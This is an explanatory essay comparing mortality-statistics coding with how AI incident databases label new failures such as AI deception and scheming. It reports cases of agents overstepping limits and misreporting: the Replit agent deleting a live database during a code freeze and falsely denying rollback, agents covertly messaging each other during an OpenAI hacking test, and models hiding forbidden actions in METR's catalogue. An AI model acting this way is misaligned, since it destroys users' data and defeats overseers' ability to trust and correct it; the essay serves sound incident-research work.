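# How AI incident records misfile new kinds of failure, and how methods from mortality statistics could find them

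## How deaths and AI incidents are assigned a cause

Cause-of-death statistics are counts of deaths, grouped by the disease, injury or event that caused them. Governments use these statistics to plan health services and to see which diseases are rising. AI incident databases, which are much newer, collect events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. They sort these events by type so that developers and regulators can learn from them. In both cases, a person or a program reads an account of what happened and picks a category from a fixed list.

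Mortality statisticians have worried about wrongly assigned causes of death for almost two centuries. William Farr, who analysed British death returns, complained in 1840 about categories such as "sudden death", "old age" and "visitation of God", as *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (2010) recounts. Statisticians have since developed methods to find deaths in the wrong category and correct the totals. AI incidents may be misfiled too. A case in which a model misled its user could be recorded as an ordinary bug, a security breach or a person's misuse of a tool, and a plain bug could be recorded as a lie. Finding out how often either happens requires evidence, starting with how each record is made.

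### From a death to a line in a table

Suppose a car hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. The wound becomes infected, and two weeks later she dies in hospital of sepsis, the body's extreme response to infection. A doctor fills in her death certificate.

The form has two parts. According to the instruction sheet from the CDC, the US public health agency, the doctor uses Part I to set out the chain of events that led to death. The immediate cause goes on line a and the underlying cause on the lowest line used. Part II is for other conditions that contributed. A good certificate for the cyclist would have sepsis on line a, an infected open fracture on line b and the collision on line c. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", in the wording given by Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's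 health agency. When someone dies by accident or violence, the underlying cause can also be the event that inflicted the fatal injury, which is why the collision belongs on line c.

The cause of death a doctor records is an opinion. In its sheet, the CDC asks for the best opinion available and accepts "probable" for a condition that nobody has definitively diagnosed. North Dakota Health and Human Services warns in its guidance that the stated causes might vary from one physician to another.

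Next, a coder turns the doctor's words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), WHO's catalogue of diseases, injuries and external causes. The ICD grew out of the International List of Causes of Death and took its modern form in 1948, when the World Health Assembly approved the sixth revision. That revision came with an international certificate, an agreement to tabulate the underlying cause, and rules for selecting it. It also extended the ICD to illness in living patients, and the number of causes eventually grew from 179 to about 20,000. Many of the additions are useful for recording a hospital admission but make no sense as the underlying cause of a death.

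The selection rules are quite mechanical. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has eight steps for finding the starting point of the chain (SP1 to SP8) and four for checking whether a special instruction changes it (M1 to M4). On the good certificate, step SP3 applies. The coder takes the first condition on the lowest used line, provided that it could have caused everything above it, so the cyclist's death is counted as a road death.

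Now suppose that the doctor is in a hurry and writes only "sepsis". CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021) tells coders to tabulate that cause when it is the only one on the certificate, so the road death is counted as a sepsis death. If the doctor instead puts sepsis in Part I and the collision in Part II, the death is more likely to be coded as a road death, because the WHO guide includes an "obvious cause" step (SP6) with a special instruction for sepsis. Coders can use the rules to correct a badly ordered certificate, but not to recover a cause that the doctor left out.

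Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) write in *Public health utility of cause of death data* that death certificates often give sepsis as the underlying cause when malaria, diabetes or a road injury may have led to it. They attribute much of the problem to training, because many physicians never learn why the ICD rules matter. Sepsis recorded as the underlying cause is a garbage code, the field's term for a code that is too vague to be an underlying cause or cannot be one.

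Finally, the statistics office publishes a table that counts each death once, by underlying cause and usually also by age, sex and year. The table often uses a shortened list of causes that merges many codes into one. A reader cannot tell from it that one of the sepsis deaths began with a car accident.

### From an AI event to a label

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions, and this one could write code and run commands. Fortune (2025) reported what followed, largely from Lemkin's social media posts. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin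 that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

Those posts serve as the doctor's certificate in this case, but their author was the injured party, had no form to fill in and could not see inside the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied with a list of repairs: separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. All three are remedies for a software fault, and none addresses why the agent gave Lemkin a false answer.

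The AI Incident Database, a public collection described below, gathered five news reports of the story into one entry, *Incident 1152*. The entry's description mentions fabricated test results, fake data and the incorrect claim about rollback. A program labeled the entry using a taxonomy (a fixed set of categories with definitions) from researchers at MIT. It labeled the type of risk "Lack of capability or robustness" and the intent "Unintentional".

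The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second collection that includes the same event. According to the summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. The explanation below the summary, also machine-written, attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse" and classifies it as economic and reputational. It also refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The entry is dated four days before Fortune's article, so the program may have had only the earliest reports.

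This label resembles the sepsis certificate in one respect. An agent that deletes a database during a freeze does lack robustness, just as the cyclist did have sepsis, but any table built on that label omits the fabrications. Still, the case for a different label is much weaker than the case for the car. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or lacked information about the recovery options. If it lacked that information, "lack of capability" is a fair description of that answer. That explains the fake data less well, though a model might also produce such data because it treated filling an empty table as its task. The public record does not establish which explanation is correct.

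Other records start inside an AI company. A laboratory incident report is a developer's own account of something its model did in testing, internal use or customers' hands. These reports are based on logs, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers monitor them. Filters screen inputs and outputs as the model runs, slower classifiers check whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews look for patterns in stored logs. Staff separate false alarms from real events, give each event a severity, then open an internal ticket and enter a likely cause. Most tickets stay in the company, but a few become published reports or notices to a regulator. Automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than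 monitors had reported 38.3% of the cases.

### The public collections

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. It defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The incident numbering has since passed 1,780, judging by an entry listed under the database's *Chatbot developers*.

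The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes in clusters of news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. By early December the monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined, roughly a third more. Some hazard entries have little substance, such as one from 2 December reporting that Elon Musk had warned, in interviews and podcasts, that AI could wipe out humanity.

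AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository that also accepts public submissions. It includes events that have become public, even those that are only potentially harmful.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and that staff have made spot checks but have not completed a systematic validation study. The error rate of the labels is therefore still unknown.

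### Deception, scheming, misuse and ordinary error

Four terms need fixing before anyone can ask whether a label is wrong.

Deception is behaviour by a model that gives people or other systems a false belief in service of some goal. For example, an agent deceives its user if it invents passing test results so that the user will accept its work. Researchers disagree about whether the model must intend the false belief, and much of the argument over individual cases is about this question.

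An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. For example, an agent might do its assigned maintenance work but also quietly switch off the logging that would reveal a project of its own. Scheming normally involves deception, but much deception is not scheming. The agent that invented test results may have had no goal beyond getting its user's task marked as done.

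Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a typical case, in which a purportedly AI-generated voice impersonated a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. The word "misuse" in the OECD's text on Replit does not fit this definition, because Lemkin had told the agent to leave the code alone.

An ordinary error is a failure in which no false belief serves a goal and no user means harm. Atherton's list also includes an example of this, a name-reading system, purportedly AI, that skipped and misannounced graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona.

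Searching these collections for the word "deceptive" can give misleading results, because most of the deceivers in them are human. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations. Atherton put another 11 under agentic systems and cybersecurity, and several of those involve people using AI to help carry out attacks. Atherton cautions that the groupings reflect what editors researched in those months and do not measure how often such harms occur.

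### Missing from the count

A case of deception can be missing from a count of deceptions because nobody recorded it, because the database rejected the record, or because it was filed under another heading. Only the third is misfiling; the first two are non-recording and call for different remedies.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an AI incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass that record to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The first filter is a particular problem for deception, because successful deception goes unnoticed.

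Incident databases refuse reports at the last filter. If a developer finds in testing that a model misleads its overseers but harms no one, that is not an incident under a definition that requires actual harm, such as the OECD's. The AI Incident Database puts such cases in a separate class its editors call "issues", which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many submissions the database refuses. It had received 5,866 submissions when it held 1,460 incidents, but the difference is not the number of refusals, because several reports often go into one incident, as five did for Replit.

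Misfiling happens after all six filters, and whether a case counts as misfiled depends on the record. If an AI agent oversteps its permissions and takes data, and the company blames a human hacker, the case is misfiled in the company's log of security breaches and missing from the AI databases.

The relation between the true number of deceptions and the published one is simple bookkeeping:

R = T − N − M_out + M_in

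Here R is the published count and T is the number of deceptions that took place. N is the number of deceptions that nobody recorded or that the database refused. M_out is the number of recorded deceptions filed under other labels, and M_in is the number of other events wrongly labelled as deception. In an invented example, 40 deceptions take place, of which 25 never reach the database and 10 are recorded as bugs. Another 3 real bugs are labelled as deception, so the published count is 8. Re-reading every entry perfectly would raise the count only to 15, because the other 25 deceptions are not in the database. If M_in were larger than N and M_out combined, the published count would be too high.

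### The missing total

For deaths, N can be close to zero. A death happens once, to one person, on one date. Most high-income countries and many middle-income ones register nearly all deaths, so their statistics offices know the total even when causes are disputed. Correcting a cause moves a death from one category to another without changing the total.

AI incidents have no such total, and it is unclear what to count. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. The AI Incident Database groups near-identical cases as "variants" under the first one reported. The OECD's monitor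 uses a four-day window, so a single event can become several entries if articles about it appear further apart. Sidhu and colleagues include among their open problems where an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats count as one incident or many.

The practical effect is large. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count cases from 2025 in which conversational AI encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database they found 12 matching entries. Six were individual cases, while others covered whole populations of users, and together the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The OECD's monitor gave 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. Their own estimate, based on usage figures and data that OpenAI had published, was about 4 million conversations.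 This estimate rests on several rough assumptions, including that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's, but no plausible adjustment would bring it close to the 12 entries or 77 matches found in the databases.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. A rising count can mean that systems cause more harm per use, that more people use them, or that journalists and editors are looking harder, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts do not separate these explanations. Kosovo accounts for a conspicuous share of the AI Incident Database's additions for mid-2026 because Atherton, after seeing reports of manipulated election videos there, searched the local press for earlier cases. A statistician who finds a hundred road deaths filed under sepsis can calculate their share of all deaths or of all road deaths, but someone who finds a hundred deceptions filed under bugs can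 calculate only their share of the database's entries.

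## How public AI incident databases label new behaviours

The AI Incident Database has no official list of causes. Outside groups contribute taxonomies, and each group is responsible for its own, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. The three taxonomies are one from MIT, one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and one called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Sidhu and colleagues point out that none covers the whole database. The label a deceptive model receives, and the chance that a reader will find the incident later, depend on which taxonomy is used.

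### The MIT fields and domains

MIT researchers designed their scheme to sort risks described in the literature, and Mylius later applied it to incidents. Part of it concerns causes. The "entity" field gives the main cause as AI, human or other. "Timing" separates events before deployment from events after it, and "intent" is for whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has totals for 988 incidents:

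| Field | Labels |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

A scheming model should be labelled with AI as the entity and "intentional" as the intent. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as the entity, because only 289 incidents have any other entity. These are unlikely all to be models with secret plans. The definition of intent may explain the number, because its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has programmed to act deceptively, so the goal can be a person's. If the classifier treats a deepfake scam as something the AI did on purpose, the scam gets the same two labels as a scheming model.

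The other part of the scheme has seven risk domains and 23 subdomains, and each incident gets one of each. Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", has these subdomains:

- 7.1: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values
- 7.2: AI possessing dangerous capabilities
- 7.3: lack of capability or robustness
- 7.4: lack of transparency or interpretability
- 7.5: AI welfare and rights

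The definitions of 7.1 and 7.2 both mention deception. A false statement by a model could also go under 3.1, which covers false or misleading information that an AI gives inadvertently, or under 7.3 if it looks like a malfunction. To choose, a coder needs to know whether the falsehood served a goal, and news reports rarely make that clear.

The wording of 7.1 is also very broad, covering systems that act in conflict with the goals of their designers or users. Read literally, it includes any coding tool that ignores an instruction, even if the tool has nothing like a goal of its own. An annotator who applied it that way would put many ordinary bugs in the category.

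### CSET's harm framework

CSET's labels start with harm, and its original framework, set out in *Adding structure to AI Harm*, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the version used on the database counts an event as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Annotators also recorded the kind of harm, the sector and how autonomously the system was operating. Two people classified each incident independently, which is more care than most public labels get. But CSET stopped the work in June 2024 after nearly 300 incidents, a year before the Replit deletion.

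An older version, covering about 100 incidents, did have fields for cause. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists three kinds of fault within the AI system. "Specification" means the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted, "robustness" means it could not cope with changed conditions or inputs, and "assurance" means nobody could adequately monitor or control it. Another field records intent, and annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

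The definitions behind those numbers fit scheming poorly. An incident counts as deliberate if the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it would expect, and as an accident if it acted unexpectedly. A model that secretly worked against its developer would surprise the developer, so the incident would count as an accident.

Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), written for CSET, returns to classifying incidents by cause. Hoffmann derived six routes by which AI leads to harm from more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three of the routes are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which a system causes through the setting where it is deployed. The intentional routes cover only the intent of developers, users and attackers.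 No route covers a model with aims of its own, and a coder would probably put harm from such a model under AI failures, which Hoffmann defines as errors, malfunctions or bias.

Hoffmann considers the six routes a comprehensive description of the database. That may be right, since the sample may have contained no such model, but there could still be a few elsewhere in the database. If such cases made up 1% of the database, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200).

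### "Known" and "potential" causes

The GMF taxonomy is the most thorough attempt to record technical causes from public reports. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes its three sets of tags, which cover what the system was meant to do, how its makers built it, and what went wrong technically. Annotators attach each tag to a passage in a news report and can add a comment explaining their choice. They mark each tag "known" if they are nearly certain that it applies, or "potential" if they think it probable.

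Outsiders seldom know the technical cause of an incident, so annotators infer it from earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was clearly translation. The annotator uses earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely technology (a neural network), and then likely failures, such as limited training data. At the time of the paper, experts had done this for about 12% of the database, and their labels were split roughly evenly between known and potential.

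GMF's open tags are an advantage for labelling new behaviours. An annotator who thinks that a model deceived its user can add a new tag and mark it "potential" without waiting for a committee to revise the list. However, relying on precedent makes new tags less likely, because when the past cases are mistranslations and misread road signs, they will suggest the causes of those errors.

The labels so far reflect older kinds of AI system. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24). The most common known failures are generalisation failure (68), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). Deception is not among these five, though it may have a rarer tag. Sidhu and colleagues warn that taxonomies can go out of date, and that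 one based on technology from before transformers (the design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

### Why a harm-first scheme can hide a new cause

Sidhu and colleagues say that GMF and the MIT causal fields classify why an incident happened, while CSET's framework and the MIT domains classify the harm. This is only partly true of the MIT domains, which mix harms such as discrimination with causes such as malicious actors and lack of robustness. Mylius describes the domains as types of risk, and had to add a separate scale for harms such as injury, death and financial loss.

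New causes of AI failure mostly produce familiar harms, so they are hard to find in a table of harms. Suppose that two AI agents each delete a company's customer records, one because it misread a command and the other to destroy evidence that it botched an earlier task. The companies lose the same data, so a harm-first scheme gives both events the same label. If the second kind of event became ten times as common, the published table would show only an increase in lost data.

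There is still a good argument for starting from harm, because a company can usually tell that its records are gone, while the cause may be visible only in unpublished logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive but useful material, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and browser history. If coders must fill in a field for cause without that material, some will guess, so GMF's "potential" is a sensible precaution.

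### The 253 failures

In the MIT labels on the AI Incident Database, 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7 are under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. At most eight are under the other four subdomains combined, including the one for AI pursuing its own goals.

Newer figures are less exact. A later breakdown on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, under malicious actors and 22% under domain 7. These figures imply about 1,200 incidents in all and about 270 in domain 7. In its breakdown by subdomain, the Initiative still describes the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 as lack of capability or robustness, but gives no count.

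The imbalance could look much the same if every label were correct, so it doesn't show that there are mislabelled deceptions among the 253. The database goes back well before capable agents existed, and includes incidents that no one could sensibly relabel as deception, such as a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 and a chess channel that YouTube's software banned by mistake in 2020. The GMF labels include many cars and face recognisers, which suggests that much of the older collection is similar.

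Agents are still a minority among recent additions. Of the 109 incidents added to the database from February to April 2026, Atherton grouped 7 as agentic or workflow failures and 5 as cybersecurity and malicious automation. Atherton assigned borderline cases by whether they were mainly an ordinary workflow failure or an adversarial or unauthorised use. That division has no obvious place for an agent that behaves unusually without an attacker. For example, the workflow group includes a coding agent that allegedly published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer after its proposed change was closed. In the next quarter's round-up, Atherton combined agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse into one group, so the two quarters' numbers are not comparable.

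The tracker's trends do not settle the matter either. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents labelled as lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over the same years the share of fraud and scams rose, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. A large enough increase in deepfake incidents would lower the share of capability and robustness failures even if their number had grown.

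The 253 incidents in 7.3 are still worth re-reading, because correcting a few labels there could greatly change the count in 7.1, which now has at most eight incidents. Suppose that 50 of the 253 involve agents capable of deceiving someone, and that careful readers find deception in 5. Moving those 5 to 7.1 would shrink 7.3 by only 2% but enlarge 7.1 by more than 60%. Wrongly relabelling five bugs as deception would enlarge 7.1 just as much, and news coverage of "rogue" AI makes that mistake easy. The difference in size between the two categories is therefore a good reason to check 7.3, but it does not measure how many incidents are misfiled there.

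### How the classifier chooses

A language model assigns the MIT labels. The version of the tool that Mylius described in 2025 calls Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the news reports, identifies the harms and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from a structured list that omits the reports' commentary, because Mylius found that the commentary contributed to errors. The commentary could still affect the causal labels, because the model assigns them in the first call, when it reads the reports.

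The tool also stores a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for its analysis. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) added a diagram of possible causes for each incident and fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations. These details help a reviewer find doubtful records, but the published totals still count a doubtful 7.3 classification the same as an obvious one.

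Less is known about labelling errors. Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's, but severity is separate from cause. The best evidence on the causal and domain labels is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on a label for each. The team compared these labels with those from eight language models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

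On the causal fields, every model scored higher than the two reviewers' agreement with each other. On subdomains, some fell short by about one incident out of ten, which the team considered too little to matter. The models varied more in consistency. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

The tracker's website now describes the classifier's agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts. That is encouraging for most purposes, but the pilot provides almost no evidence about rare categories. Only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7. Even if both had involved an AI pursuing its own goals, and the classifier had identified both, its true sensitivity to such cases could be as low as 22%, because a classifier with that sensitivity would still identify both about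 one time in twenty. The reviewers also worked from the same reports and instructions as the models, so if the reports left out the evidence of deception, they would agree on the same wrong label. The team plans a larger study, which could provide the error rates needed to correct the totals.

Some errors may come from the rule that each incident gets one label per taxonomy. The MIT team suggests scoring the relevance of every category instead. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, already allows several MIT domain tags per incident, so an agent that broke something and then lied about it could be tagged for both. *RiskNet* still gives each incident a single causal tag, which records the entity as AI or human and the intent as intentional or unintentional. It has no "other" option for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

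### One deletion under five schemes

The Replit deletion shows how these differences affect the labelling of a single event. Its entry in the AI Incident Database has only the MIT labels, so the CSET and GMF labels below are ones a coder could reasonably choose from the definitions. The last row comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a separate catalogue of incidents involving AI agents.

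| Scheme | Labels for the Replit deletion | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | AI, unintentional, post-deployment; lack of capability or robustness | Published, assigned by a language model |
| CSET, both versions | Harm caused; accident; specification or assurance fault; high autonomy, or medium if Lemkin could step in | Applying the definitions |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure, possibly with a failure of human oversight | Applying the definitions |
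| GMF | Goal: code generation. Failures: unsafe access (known); misinformation or a new "deception" tag (potential) | Applying the definitions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Semi-autonomous; realised harm | Published, assigned by people |
| | Agent acted; failure without an adversary | Applying the definitions |

These labels describe different faults, and none of them attributes the incident to a person misusing the agent. The MIT label means that the agent was not capable or robust enough. "Specification" means, roughly, that it did something other than what its operator wanted, and "unsafe access" points to the engineers who let it reach a live database. All three can be true at once. The possible deception would get its own label only in GMF, and only if the annotator thought to add one.

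The classifier had access to the accusation that the tool lied. In three of the five headlines attached to the entry, The Register, Cybernews and The Cyber Express accuse it of lying or telling "fibs". The classifier may have discounted this as colourful journalism, which would be reasonable. Fortune also reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands, but an agent's account of its own conduct is generated text and may be wrong.

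A better defence of the label comes from death certificates. According to the database, the deletion caused the loss and the false statement about rollback delayed the recovery. A coder looking for the underlying cause would choose the deletion, whatever the reason for the false statement. On a death certificate, however, the doctor could still enter the delay in Part II as a contributing condition. The MIT scheme has no equivalent of Part II, so the false statement appears only in the entry's description and is not counted in any table.

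The accounts differ even on the harm. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, that denies this was a catastrophic software failure and credits Replit with recovering the data. Fortune credited Lemkin with the recovery. Kumar and colleagues count the event as real data loss. A coder could rate the severity quite differently depending on which account they read first.

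### A registry that must record who acted

Kumar and colleagues set out to record details that general databases leave optional. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

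The curator had to assign every record to one of four roles. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI was the target of someone else's action in 69, a person acted on the AI's output in 36, and someone only elicited a response in 2. Other required fields cover how the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. When a researcher shows that an attack on an agent would work, the registry classifies this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm.

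The 487 include 92 safety failures in which no adversary supplied the trigger, and 87 of these caused realised harm. They are an obvious place to look for misfiled deception, since an adversary's attack can't explain them. The agent acted in 82 of them, but only 38 of those involve generative AI. The other 44 involve embodied autonomous systems, where a fault in perception or control is a much more likely explanation than deception. The 38 would make a manageable first batch for anyone willing to read the original sources.

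Kumar and colleagues also flagged 113 of the registry's records as debatable because it was unclear who acted, and worked out how much this doubt could change the results. As coded, 124 of the 380 records in which the agent acted (33%) involved realised harm. Without the disputed records, the share is 100 of 315 (32%). They then assigned the disputed records to make the share as low as possible, and again to make it as high as possible.

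The published results imply that about 56 of the disputed records involved realised harm and about 57 did not. For the lowest share, the agent gets the blame only for the harmless ones. For the highest, it gets the blame only for the harmful ones:

lowest share = 100 / (315 + 57) ≈ 27%

highest share = (100 + 56) / (315 + 56) ≈ 42%

The range of 27% to 42% shows how far the answer could move if the curators were wrong about the disputed records, and is not a sampling margin of error. The MIT totals have no comparable range. Someone could produce one for deception by marking the doubtful incidents in 7.3 and counting the total twice, first with all of them as deceptive and then with none. The range would probably be wide, but it would be more informative than the figure of eight or fewer alone.

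These percentages don't measure the risk of using an agent, because the registry contains only what people chose to publish. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and excluding that site raises the share of the group with realised harm from 24% to 31%. The labels also need independent checking. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, and Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

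Knowing who acted also doesn't tell a reader why. The registry uses a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and the nearest category to scheming is "Rogue Agents". That category covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their authorised scope, including agents that an adversary is operating. A reader can use the registry's other fields to exclude cases involving an adversary, but an agent that lied would still have the same tag as one that exceeded its permissions by mistake.

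## How AI laboratories and regulators record model misconduct

The companies that build AI models have much of the evidence that public databases lack, but they don't keep one list of everything their models do wrong. An employee who notices odd behaviour may open a bug ticket, alert the security team or tell the researchers who study the model, and the people who handle these reports define "incident" differently.

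### Where a company writes it down

An "incident" on a company's public status page is a fault in the service. A typical entry, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), records a problem with one model that took just under two hours from investigation to fix. Customers read the page to find out whether the service is down, so a company wouldn't use it to report that a model had lied.

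Engineers use a bug tracker for faults they can fix. If a coding agent reports that tests passed when it never ran them, an engineer might log this as a fault in the testing tool, repair the tool and close the ticket. The false report would then count as a bug.

Security staff, by contrast, work to find out how an intruder got in and to shut the intruder out. This focus can lead them to categorize an incident early, as an example from OpenAI shows. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning of the company's research network. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they traced the scanning to AI agents taking a hacking test, and saw that the agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

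A week later the agents' activity took Artifactory offline. Staff opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, and testing resumed on 7 July. These repairs were sensible for a security problem, but they did not explain why agents that should have been working alone had begun to cooperate. Another team had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

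Developers are more likely to call concealment by its name in a system card, the report they publish with a new model, because the card describes how the model behaves. Futurism reported rare cases in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to hide actions that it appeared to know were forbidden. Research blogs use similar language. Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and treats these as failures that developers can measure and guard against. The same hidden code change could therefore be recorded as a bug, a breach or misalignment (a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions), depending on who heard about it first.

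### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected cases from several of these channels. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent deliberately took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models' abilities, and companies taking part in one of its assessments shared another 2 anonymously. A language model found the remaining 24 by searching public documents. Of those, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post.

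METR scores every incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task, and in the highest, it resists a human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within its tier. An agent that deletes a file and hides the deletion gets an overreach score for deleting the file and a deception score for hiding it.

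Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had used it.

The 25 cases make up 57% of the catalogue, but this share is not an estimate of how often misbehaving agents deceive people. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating because they looked most interesting after a quick review, and concealment makes a case more interesting. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Many of the public descriptions are too short to grade easily.

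The 21 Anthropic cases also don't establish that Anthropic's models behave worst, because Anthropic may simply publish more. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. A company may still have an unreported case on file, perhaps under a milder name, where an investigator with access could find it. If the company never noticed the case, the only trace may be in logs that nobody has read.

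### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and refers throughout to an "attacker". The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but thought it might be a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the case to law enforcement. Anyone classifying the event that week would probably have recorded it as misuse by an unknown person.

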